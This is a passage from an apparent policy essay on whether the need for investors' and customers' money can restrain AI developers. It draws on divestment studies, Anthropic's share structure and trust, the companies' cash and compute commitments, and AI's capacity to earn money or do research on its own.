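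They explained that the companies already had very little business in South Africa. The case is therefore a poor guide to how divestment would affect a company whose main business was the target. The study also measured only prices, and the campaign may have helped to isolate the regime politically without affecting prices.

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modeled a market in which "green" investors refuse to hold polluters' shares. The remaining investors have to hold more of those shares than they would like, which exposes them to more risk, so they will only buy at a lower price. This raises the polluters' cost of capital, and a polluter cleans up if the increase costs more than cleaning up would. With realistic numbers, green investors needed to control more than 20% of the money invested before any polluter reformed. At the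 time, they controlled at most 10%.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates a much smaller effect, with the cost of capital rising by just 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. Its formula has three inputs. By its estimate, socially conscious investors hold under 2% of American stock market wealth, and they avoid about a quarter of companies. The third input is how closely the avoided companies' returns follow those of other companies. They follow them very closely, so ordinary investors need hardly any inducement to swap one kind of share for the other.

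Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that socially conscious investors would have to make up more than 80% of the market to have a substantial effect. They also found little effect on share prices when companies entered or left the index followed by the largest social index fund. A trade group for ethical investing counts far more money as socially conscious, but using the group's figure raises the estimate to only 8 basis points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*.

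Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, think this leaves out an important group, the many ordinary investors who own funds that track the whole market. Such funds do not buy more of a company just because green investors are selling, so a much smaller group of active investors has to absorb the shares and wants a bigger discount for doing so. The table converts both sets of estimates into the extra profit that a $1 billion project would have to earn each year. If investors normally require an 8% return, the project already has to earn $80 million a year.

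| Estimate | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) | Extra profit needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen, main case | 0.44 | $44,000 |
| Same formula, trade group's count of ethical money | 8 | $800,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues, fewest green and most active investors | 1–2 | $100,000–$200,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 15% green and very few active investors | 18–24 | $1.8–2.4 million |
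| Cheng and colleagues, 30% green | 41–49 | $4.1–4.9 million |

Even the effect in the bottom row would stop only projects that were barely worth doing. A developer that expects an AI system to earn many times its cost would hardly notice it. Some studies of actual returns find much larger effects. Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate by Hong and Kacperczyk that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies return an extra 250 basis points a year, or $25 million on the same project. But those companies face more lawsuits, and investors may want compensation for that risk whether or not anyone shuns the shares.

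Divestment from one AI developer would probably have less effect than these models suggest, because other investors would have to buy only one company's shares. The effect would be larger if campaigners targeted the whole industry and its shares tended to fall together. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the cost of capital for the worst polluters rises by 93 to 136 basis points when they are all heavily exposed to climate policy, because active investors then face the same risk in each company they buy.

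### Refusing to lend

Refusing companies new money seems to work better. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) studied banks that had decided to stop financing coal. Power companies that had relied on those banks raised less money, found little financing elsewhere and became more likely to close coal plants. In the journal version, Green and Vallee estimate that the banks' policies cut emissions by the equivalent of 0.62 gigatons of carbon dioxide.

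This result conflicts with Berk and van Binsbergen's view of the primary market. They argue that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little because plenty of other investors will fund it instead, and that a socially minded investor does more good by funding worthwhile projects that lose money. Which view is right depends on how easily a company can find another funder. Few banks knew the coal business well, and many of those were leaving it. An AI developer with several technology giants eager to fund it is in a much stronger position, but it could become just as exposed as a coal company if it needed more money than any of the remaining funders could supply.

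Withholding money from a company can also backfire. According to *Counterproductive sustainable investing*, polluting companies pollute more when they are short of finance, while clean companies improve very little when finance gets cheaper. An AI developer short of cash might similarly cut safety testing before anything that brought in revenue.

### When staying does more than leaving

A shareholder who sells also gives up a vote. In Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's model, a company can pay to stop polluting, and its shareholders vote on whether it must. Suppose stopping costs $60 million and prevents $100 million of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $60, while society would gain a net $40 million. If that shareholder cares about other people's welfare even 1/100,000 as much as their own, that gain is worth $400 to them, so they vote to stop. So voting produces the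 best outcome for society if most shareholders are even slightly public-spirited.

Selling shares to change a company takes more commitment from investors than voting does. Selfish investors buy the shares at a small discount and undo much of the effect, so only the most committed investors sell. If even they would not pay most of the cleanup cost themselves, nobody sells and the company keeps polluting. Selling can also push a company into a cleanup that costs more than the harm it prevents. But when most shareholders are purely selfish, they will always vote for pollution, so selling works better than voting.

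Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) offer some evidence for staying invested. They found that a company's emissions fell when environmentally minded public pension funds came to own more of it. Managers may have been trying to please these shareholders, since the funds did not seem to achieve this by filing more proposals or voting against directors. If so, selling to less concerned investors removes a reason to behave well, and the company could pollute more than before.

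These arguments for staying assume that shareholders' votes or preferences count. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales even assume a binding vote, whereas American shareholder proposals are usually advisory. If a company's founders can outvote everyone else, the other shareholders can lose even when all of them are public-spirited. Selling their shares is then the only option they have left, though it is the weaker one.

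### Do share prices reflect AI risks?

If investors already worry about harm from AI, share prices might reflect that without any campaign. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tested this with 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. Software grouped the articles by topic and matched the topics to a standard list of AI risks. Shen then measured how strongly each American company's shares reacted to unexpected news about each kind of risk, and whether the more sensitive shares earned different returns the following month. A consistent difference would mean that investors want to be paid for bearing that risk.

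Only news about misinformation showed a reliable difference in returns. The shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49% to 0.57% more per month than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. Before adjustment, the gap was 0.43%, which could have been chance. News about privacy and security, misuse by malicious actors, or economic and environmental harm had no reliable effect.

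Even the misinformation result probably has little to do with misinformation, because the category spiked on news such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, White House orders and companies' safety pledges. Shen therefore reads it as a measure of how clear AI policy is, and concludes that investors want a higher return on shares that do badly when policy is uncertain.

Shen could not test the category that matters most for highly capable AI, system safety and failures, because none of the news topics matched it closely enough. Shen also looked for risks that affect many companies at once, so the study would miss a fall in one developer's shares after its own misconduct. The data end before Anthropic listed. These results therefore do not rule out that investors would punish a reckless developer, but they give no sign that the stock market already penalizes companies for the danger their AI poses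 to others.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Founders of technology companies often arrange to keep control after selling most of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed in October for its share sale, describes five classes of stock on its cover. The company offered the public only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
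| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes, as for Class A |

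The founders' single share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares exist, so other shareholders can't outvote the founders on these matters by buying or selling shares. If the other shareholders have 1 billion votes, the founders' share has about 1.004 billion, and if they have 2 billion, it has about 2.008 billion. Class N shares gain votes when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, because they generally turn into Class A shares, but the founders' total then rises to keep their share of the vote at 50.1%.

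Despite the founders' majority, the trust chooses most of the board, and Anthropic intends its trustees to be independent people with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the trust's power to choose directors makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which lets it opt out of some requirements for independent directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

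Trustees with no shares put no weight on today's price or the later one (ω₁ and ω₂ are both zero in Admati and Pfleiderer's terms). The arrangement is meant to protect them from investors who want Anthropic to cut corners for profit, but it protects them equally from investors who sell because they think the company is being reckless. A falling price would influence the trustees only if they believed it would harm the company's stated mission of developing AI responsibly.

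Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's share structure with those at Meta and Musk's companies in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each, while the public gets one vote per share. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Musk's xAI, offered Class A shares to the public while Musk kept control. Zuckerberg's votes come with a large stake in Meta's profits, so a fall in the share price costs him a great deal of money. Anthropic's Class F share has no financial value. The founders own other shares and would lose money if the price fell, but their majority does not depend on how many of those shares they keep.

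Investors who sell Anthropic's shares therefore cannot bring in a hostile bidder or help elect a new board. Berk and van Binsbergen's alternative to divestment, buying enough shares to change a company's leadership, fails for the same reason. Sellers can still reduce the founders' wealth and the value of employees' shares, and make Anthropic's next round of funding more expensive. Pressure on employees may have the most effect, because they can leave and, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need their support to overrule the trust.

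The business partners who hold Class N shares have no vote to lose by selling. Some also supply computing power or credit, and could threaten to withhold it as well as to sell their shares, if they were willing to give up a very large customer. Ordinary investors have the most influence just before a company asks them for new money and the least just after they provide it, and in November 2026 Anthropic had just completed one of the largest share sales in history.

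## How much do AI developers need other people's money now?

Anthropic and OpenAI are the largest developers whose main business is selling AI. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had enough cash to pay its computing bills for more than two years even if every customer left. OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, which would cover only about five months of its cash burn (cash spending minus cash income).

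Both have also made large compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years. Some of these contracts run for a decade or more, while customers can leave within a month, so a developer with plenty of cash now may still depend heavily on future revenue from customers.

### Is Anthropic profitable?

Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It made a profit by some measures but not by others.

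| Measure | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | –$80.7 billion | –$23.3 billion |
| Operating result | –$693 million | –$567 million |
| Adjusted operating result | +$1.62 billion | +$2.46 billion |

Anthropic's net losses are mostly an accounting effect. The company had borrowed from investors on terms that let them take shares instead of repayment. As its valuation rose, those shares became more valuable, and accountants count the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the $104 billion lost over nine months to this adjustment.

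The operating result leaves out the loans but counts pay in shares and, in the third quarter, a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The adjusted result leaves out all of these. It makes the company's finances look the best of the three, but it omits a real cost to the other owners, whose stakes are diluted when employees are given shares.

Cash matters more than any of these for measuring dependence. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half and that it spent $482 million on buildings and equipment, leaving about $3.45 billion. Anthropic could therefore have kept running during those six months without new money from investors. It still raised $65 billion from them in May because it wanted to grow much faster than its earnings would allow.

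The third quarter was harder because demand exceeded the computing capacity Anthropic had booked. It spent $5 billion on more at short notice, which costs far more than renting capacity years ahead.

### How far would Anthropic's money go?

Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic had on hand $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. Tully's figure of $122 billion covers cash and short-term investments after the May fundraising. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $146.6 billion, including a credit line that Anthropic could still draw on.

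The share sale in November nearly doubled this reserve. Reports of the sale's size differ because it grew. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put it at $81.3 billion, the value of 980 million shares at $83 each. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the final total to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, before fees, and the other $2 billion or so went to shareholders selling their own shares. In a separate private sale, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid Anthropic $26.0 billion for non-voting shares.

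Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, even though Anthropic had asked them not to think of the purchase in "purely transactional terms" and told them it would balance profit against the public good. Investors often order more than they expect to get, so real demand was probably lower. Even so, a large group could have stayed away on principle without stopping the sale.

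Anthropic's spending commitments also grew. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion, based on the October prospectus. An amendment on 2 November listed $895.4 billion, and another on 10 November raised that to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of this is for computing and related infrastructure.

Some of these commitments are firmer than others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the early November total is in deals that include a right to terminate or that begin only if certain conditions hold. Other contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it never uses it. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that $441 billion (70%) was non-cancellable. The totals exclude an estimated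 $150 billion to $175 billion for computing that Anthropic expects to buy in amounts it has not fixed.

Anthropic held $131 billion before listing and raised another $91.6 billion and $26.0 billion in November, for a total of $248.6 billion. The table compares this total with several versions of the bill.

| Commitments counted | Amount | Share that $248.6 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion | All of it, 3.5 times over |
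| Expected before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | 55% |
| Early November total, without terminable or conditional deals | $681.6 billion | 36% |
| Full total on 10 November | $900.9 billion | 28% |
| Full total plus $175 billion for computing with no fixed amount | $1,075.9 billion | 23% |

The share covered would be 30% using the older headline figures of $81.3 billion for the public sale and $800 billion for the commitments. That is close to the table's 28% for the full total because both older figures were too low.

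If every customer left Anthropic tomorrow and no investor stepped in, the company would owe $70.7 billion in the first year and then, if the payments were evenly spread, about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Its cash would last until roughly the spring of 2029. Wages and other costs would use up the cash sooner, and cancelling some contracts would make it last longer. Losing all its customers would therefore take a long time to put the company out of business, although its managers would surely react long before the cash ran out.

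Anthropic's plans assume many more customers than it has. Its commitments up to 2030 average about $106 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion on an annual basis. Anthropic says its ability to pay depends on growth in customers and revenue. At a conference in December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that a developer has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much it can sell. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the worst tenth of the outcomes it considers possible.

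Anthropic's customers can also cut their spending easily. Charges based on use made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a business can punish Anthropic by sending fewer requests, without canceling anything. At the end of September, about 250 customers were each spending more than $10 million a year, and the company would notice if a handful of them cut back together.

So far, customers have mostly been spending more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were paying roughly nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Their bargaining has won them lower prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. No comparable concessions on safety testing or surveillance are publicly known, though a company might keep them private.

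### OpenAI's much larger burn

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so most figures for its finances come from leaks to the press. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that it ended September with annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Annualised revenue projects the latest rate of sales over a full year, so it exceeds four times the quarterly figure when sales are rising. At the end of November, annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's target.

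OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, or about $13.5 billion including stock-based pay. On the adjusted measure, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent about 85 cents. Their sales are harder to compare. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic books the sale as revenue, but when a partner sells OpenAI's models, OpenAI sometimes books only the part it keeps.

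OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). It expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, so its total cash spending must be about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027.

The size of OpenAI's compute commitments is less clear than Anthropic's. Altman spoke in November 2025 of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030, and a presentation in July seems to have raised the figure to $856 billion. These totals mix signed contracts with plans, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion. The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, which investors or lenders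 would have to supply.

Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI gave them more time to join its $20 billion round at a $1.25 trillion valuation. The company has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. One investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another" in value. OpenAI was not about to run out of cash, because in March it had announced $122 billion in commitments from investors, though not all of it was payable at once. But investors' strongest threat is to refuse new money, and OpenAI is far more exposed to that than Anthropic.

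If OpenAI lost a fifth of its revenue and its costs stayed the same, its cash burn would rise by the amount of the lost revenue.

| Year | Expected revenue | Expected cash burn | Revenue lost | New cash burn | Increase in burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $35 billion | $45 billion | $7 billion | $52 billion | 16% |
| 2027 | $105 billion | $40 billion | $21 billion | $61 billion | 53% |

Based instead on the annualised $50 billion, the loss would be $10 billion and would raise the 2026 burn by 22%, to $55 billion. In practice, costs would fall a little because serving fewer customers takes less computing, unless OpenAI had already committed to pay for the capacity.

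Even the smallest of these losses, $7 billion, is nearly 12 times the most that the QuitGPT boycott could have cost in a year. The damage is larger in 2027 because OpenAI is counting on customers to pay for a much bigger share of its spending. OpenAI could be in trouble without losing any customers. If its 2027 revenue came to $50 billion and it spent as planned, it would burn $95 billion.

### What the pressure made OpenAI do

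On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo that made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main measure of success. This measure gives money that arrives soon more weight than the same amount arriving later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that Brockman told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to stop pursuing substitute measures such as the number of weekly users. He also said projects should aim for results within six months instead of two years. OpenAI would still make some long-term bets, including on drug development, and keep investing in its most advanced models.

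Brockman explained that OpenAI would face closer scrutiny of its business once it listed its shares. The need for money was therefore clearly influencing the company, or at least its president's instructions to staff, but it was pushing OpenAI towards sales. Nothing in the reports of the memo suggests that customers or investors had asked for more caution.

The inequality for deterrence, p × L × w > B, helps explain why needing money doesn't make a company careful. When the conduct itself earns money, its value to the controller (B) depends on w, the value of each dollar, just as the threat does. If it earns R dollars, B equals w × R, so the condition becomes

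p × L × w > w × R, or simply p × L > R

The value of a dollar cancels out, so only the expected loss (p × L) and the gain (R) matter. Suppose skipping a safety review brings in $300 million of extra sales but carries a 40% chance of losing customers worth $200 million. The expected loss is only $80 million, so the controller skips the review no matter how much the company needs cash. Greater dependence on money increases the weight of both the possible loss and the gain by the same factor.

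Discounting future income further weakens customers' restraint on a developer when the sales come first and the customers leave later. Suppose a shortcut earns $100 million now but drives away $150 million of business in two years. A patient company would refuse it. A company that values money 30% less for each year of delay would treat the later loss as only about $74 million and take the shortcut. A company that plans only six months ahead might ignore the loss altogether.

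Needing money restrains a controller much better when the conduct brings something other than money, such as political influence, revenge or control over rivals. In that case B does not rise with w, and a controller who needs revenue has more to lose. Such conduct was hard to deter at X, where Musk could bear the loss of the advertisers he insulted. Losing the need for revenue would therefore remove one motive for cutting corners, but it would also remove a restraint on a controller who wants power.

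Anthropic also faces commercial pressure, despite its cash. It told investors that customers it had flagged supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue, and that tighter enforcement might reduce its sales. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its AI to improve its AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide agreement. Market discipline discourages restraint when a developer fears losing customers to a faster rival.

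### Developers with money from elsewhere

Some developers have tried to avoid this pressure by not selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024. They planned to build superintelligence before any other product, and said their business model would insulate safety and progress from "short-term commercial pressures". Investors had put about $3 billion into the company by 2025.

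Safe Superintelligence has no customers to lose, so it is less exposed to customer exit than any other well-known developer. It relies on investors instead. They cannot take back the $3 billion they invested, and they have little influence until the company needs more. How soon that happens depends on how much its research costs. Sutskever argued in 2025 that larger rivals use much of their computing to serve customers, so the gap in research computing is smaller than the gap in budgets. But OpenAI expects to burn $3 billion in less than a month, and a company that wanted to compete at that scale would have to raise more from investors or start selling something.

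The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for the early models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Liang Wenfeng founded both companies. He said in a 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that the American ban on exporting advanced chips was. DeepSeek lets people download many of its models for free, so users who object to its conduct may have no subscription to cancel. High-Flyer's clients could still withdraw their money, but they would probably do so because of poor returns rather than DeepSeek's conduct.

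Google and Meta pay for AI mainly with advertising revenue. In 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $295 billion from advertising, and Meta earned about $196 billion. Users who quit Google's Gemini chatbot in protest would hardly reduce its advertising revenue unless they also stopped using its search engine or YouTube. Advertisers' payments matter most, but advertisers care mainly about reaching buyers, and the failed Facebook boycott showed that even famous brands have little influence.

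Google and Meta don't depend on AI customers because they have advertising income, but AI is becoming expensive even for them. Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion in cash in 2025, and early in 2026 it forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. Meta's operations brought in about $116 billion, and it forecast spending of $115 billion to $135 billion. Both have borrowed heavily by selling bonds. Unlike OpenAI, they could cut their spending and stop borrowing, but for now they too want investors' money.

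Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, so money from rockets and satellite internet can now support it. SpaceX also raised $75 billion when it listed in June, or $86.2 billion after its banks sold extra shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that SpaceX's prospectus included a deal to rent out computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029, and identifies the customer as Anthropic, a competitor. By the autumn, Anthropic's computing deals with SpaceX were worth more than $100 billion in total, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*.

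Google has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services. Someone who leaves Gemini or xAI's chatbot, Grok, for Claude may therefore still be sending money indirectly to the company they left. A developer loses less money from a boycott if it also rents computing power to the rivals its customers switch to.

All of these companies still need some of other people's money. Safe Superintelligence needs none from customers, DeepSeek could do without outside investors at first, and Google, Meta and SpaceX can afford to lose their AI customers for a long time. The customers and investors they still depend on could hurt them by withholding money, but most have no particular reason to care how the AI is used.

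### Does the need for money grow with capability?

AI developers may well become more dependent on outsiders' money as their systems improve. Each generation of models has taken more computing to train, and a better model attracts more use, which takes more computing to serve. A developer that stops expanding will lose customers to rivals that continue. Deutscher reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments, excluding leases, grew from $55 billion at the start of 2026 to about $314 billion by the third quarter. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has ordered. OpenAI forecasts that its cash spending will rise by about 80% in 2027. If even Google and Meta are borrowing, a smaller company has little hope of paying for the next generation of models alone.

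On this view, the developers with the most capable AI also have the most to lose from offending their funders. This view fits OpenAI's position in December 2026 well.

But the argument holds only while developers need outside money to buy computing. If their income grows faster than their computing bill, they can spend more without depending more on investors. Tully reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing infrastructure rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, each dollar spent on computing pays for itself and leaves about another dollar for wages, research and more computing. Retained earnings freed the corporations Galbraith described from their bankers in much the same way. But the improvement can reverse, as it did in the expensive third quarter, when Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19%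 to 15%.

Profits of this kind would free Anthropic from investors but leave it just as dependent on customers. To do without customers too, it would need AI systems that earned money some other way or directly produced what the money now buys. The argument also depends on the race continuing. A developer with a secure lead, or one whose rivals had all agreed to slow down, could stop expanding and operate on much less money.

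Owning computers instead of renting them would also help a developer get by without other people's money. Anthropic is building its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct, and has begun buying chips for some data centres that other companies operate. A developer that has paid for its chips can keep running them for years if it can get electricity, repairs and somewhere to house them, while one that rents all its computing loses it soon after it stops paying.

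## Could a developer's own AI earn enough to replace its customers and investors?

In 2019, before OpenAI had made any revenue, a journalist asked Sam Altman how the company planned to earn some. Altman answered that nobody there had any idea. He said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return" (Merchant, 2024, *AI Generated Business*). The audience laughed, and Altman told them he actually believed this would happen.

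Altman was describing a form of self-funding. A self-funding developer covers all its spending with what its own AI systems earn or produce, without new outside capital. OpenAI never tried the plan. It found investors, then subscribers and business customers, and Merchant argues that the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people across most mental work) helped attract them.

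OpenAI also warned investors in writing. Its website told them to treat an investment as something like a donation, as heise online's *Investments are donations* reported, and added that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* mentioned both the warning and a funding round, led by SoftBank, that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so the warning clearly did not deter every investor. At the time, OpenAI capped what investors could earn. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders have held ordinary stock with no cap since a restructuring in October 2025. The company has also removed the warning from that page.

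The warning concerned what investors might get back and did not mean that OpenAI could do without them. A developer that funded itself would still be earning money from somebody, and it would have to earn a great deal. OpenAI expects to spend about $80 billion in cash in 2026, and each possible source of income can be compared with that figure.

### How much work can AI do unaided?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The previous version of Fable scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

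The index measures the quality of the work, not how much a developer could earn from it. Its 240 projects were worth a little over $140,000, or about $600 each, so a developer would have to complete about 133 million of them a year to take in $80 billion. Upwork, one of the largest online freelance marketplaces, handles only about $4 billion of work a year. Freelancing is far too small a market, so the developer would have to sell employers the kind of work that their own staff do now.

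Developers also measure how much of their own research AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that researchers gave to agents and would take a person two to four hours. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated how much of its research and development Claude led under human supervision. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session as well as the researcher did.

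| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects done at least as well as by a professional | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Claude's choice of next step matched the researcher's judgment | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

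All four figures rose quickly, but the two company-wide ones have limitations. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and presumably kept the ones they expected an agent to fail. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic's 26% is based on ratings by its own models.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini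 releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI now does useful work on every model but the lab's overall rate of improvement has not changed much. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer results.

AI can do a lot of research without speeding it up much. If AI does a share s of the work instantly, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. With Anthropic's 26%, that is 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports a similar judgment from Anthropic in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

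### Why doing the work is not the same as profiting from it

Suppose an AI system can finish a $600 project with $20 of computing. If only one developer has this system, it can charge almost $600 and keep about $580. If several rivals have equally good systems, they can undercut each other until the price is close to $20, and the client keeps most of the saving. The table shows how many projects a developer would have to complete in a year to pay for $80 billion of other spending.

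| Price of a project | Left after $20 of computing | Projects needed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $600 (no rivals) | $580 | 138 million |
| $100 (weaker rivals) | $80 | 1 billion |
| $25 (equal rivals) | $5 | 16 billion |

Sixteen billion projects is about two for every person on Earth. So if everyone else's AI improves too, a developer's AI can get better and do far more work while the developer is still short of money.

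Several writers share Narayanan and Kapur's expectation that prices will fall towards cost, as in the bottom row. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) adds that the best models lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers a few months behind give away similar ones. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually*, a forum post, estimates that rivals catch up in 6 to 12 months, partly because they can train on a leading model's answers (distillation). Another post, *Unit economics vs the singularity*, compares AI with electricity and oil, which transformed the economy but usually sell for little more than they cost to supply.

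Anthropic's prices fit this view. In April 2026 it charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that customers sent to Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, and $125 per million tokens that the model produced. The successor, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 and $40, or 68% less. Part of that drop may reflect lower computing costs, and that part wouldn't reduce Anthropic's profit.

Competition had not pushed prices down to cost by the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was about twice its spending on computing infrastructure. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. One likely reason prices stayed above cost is that computing was scarce, so no developer could serve all the customers who wanted a good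 model, and none had to cut prices to the minimum. Such profits could shrink as developers build more data centres.

A developer can escape the bottom row if it has something its rivals cannot copy, which is why it might want to keep the best model for itself.

### Is the best model too valuable to sell?

In July 2026 Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued that leading developers might stop selling access to their best models and sell only the products they make with them. In its view, a developer with a long lead should sell access at a high price, because nobody can undercut it. When five or six developers are nearly tied, access earns little and the profit comes from good products. A developer with a narrow lead, which is how Big Technology saw OpenAI and Anthropic, can withhold its best model so that its own products can do things that competitors'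 products, built on last year's AI, cannot.

AI developers have already begun competing with their customers. Cursor, a popular coding tool, ran largely on Anthropic's models until Anthropic brought out a rival, Claude Code. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* reports that these two products and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot now have roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, totaling more than 70%. OpenAI has also moved into services. Shisa.AI's *AI value chain* describes a subsidiary, backed by $4 billion, that sends engineers to work inside customers' companies.

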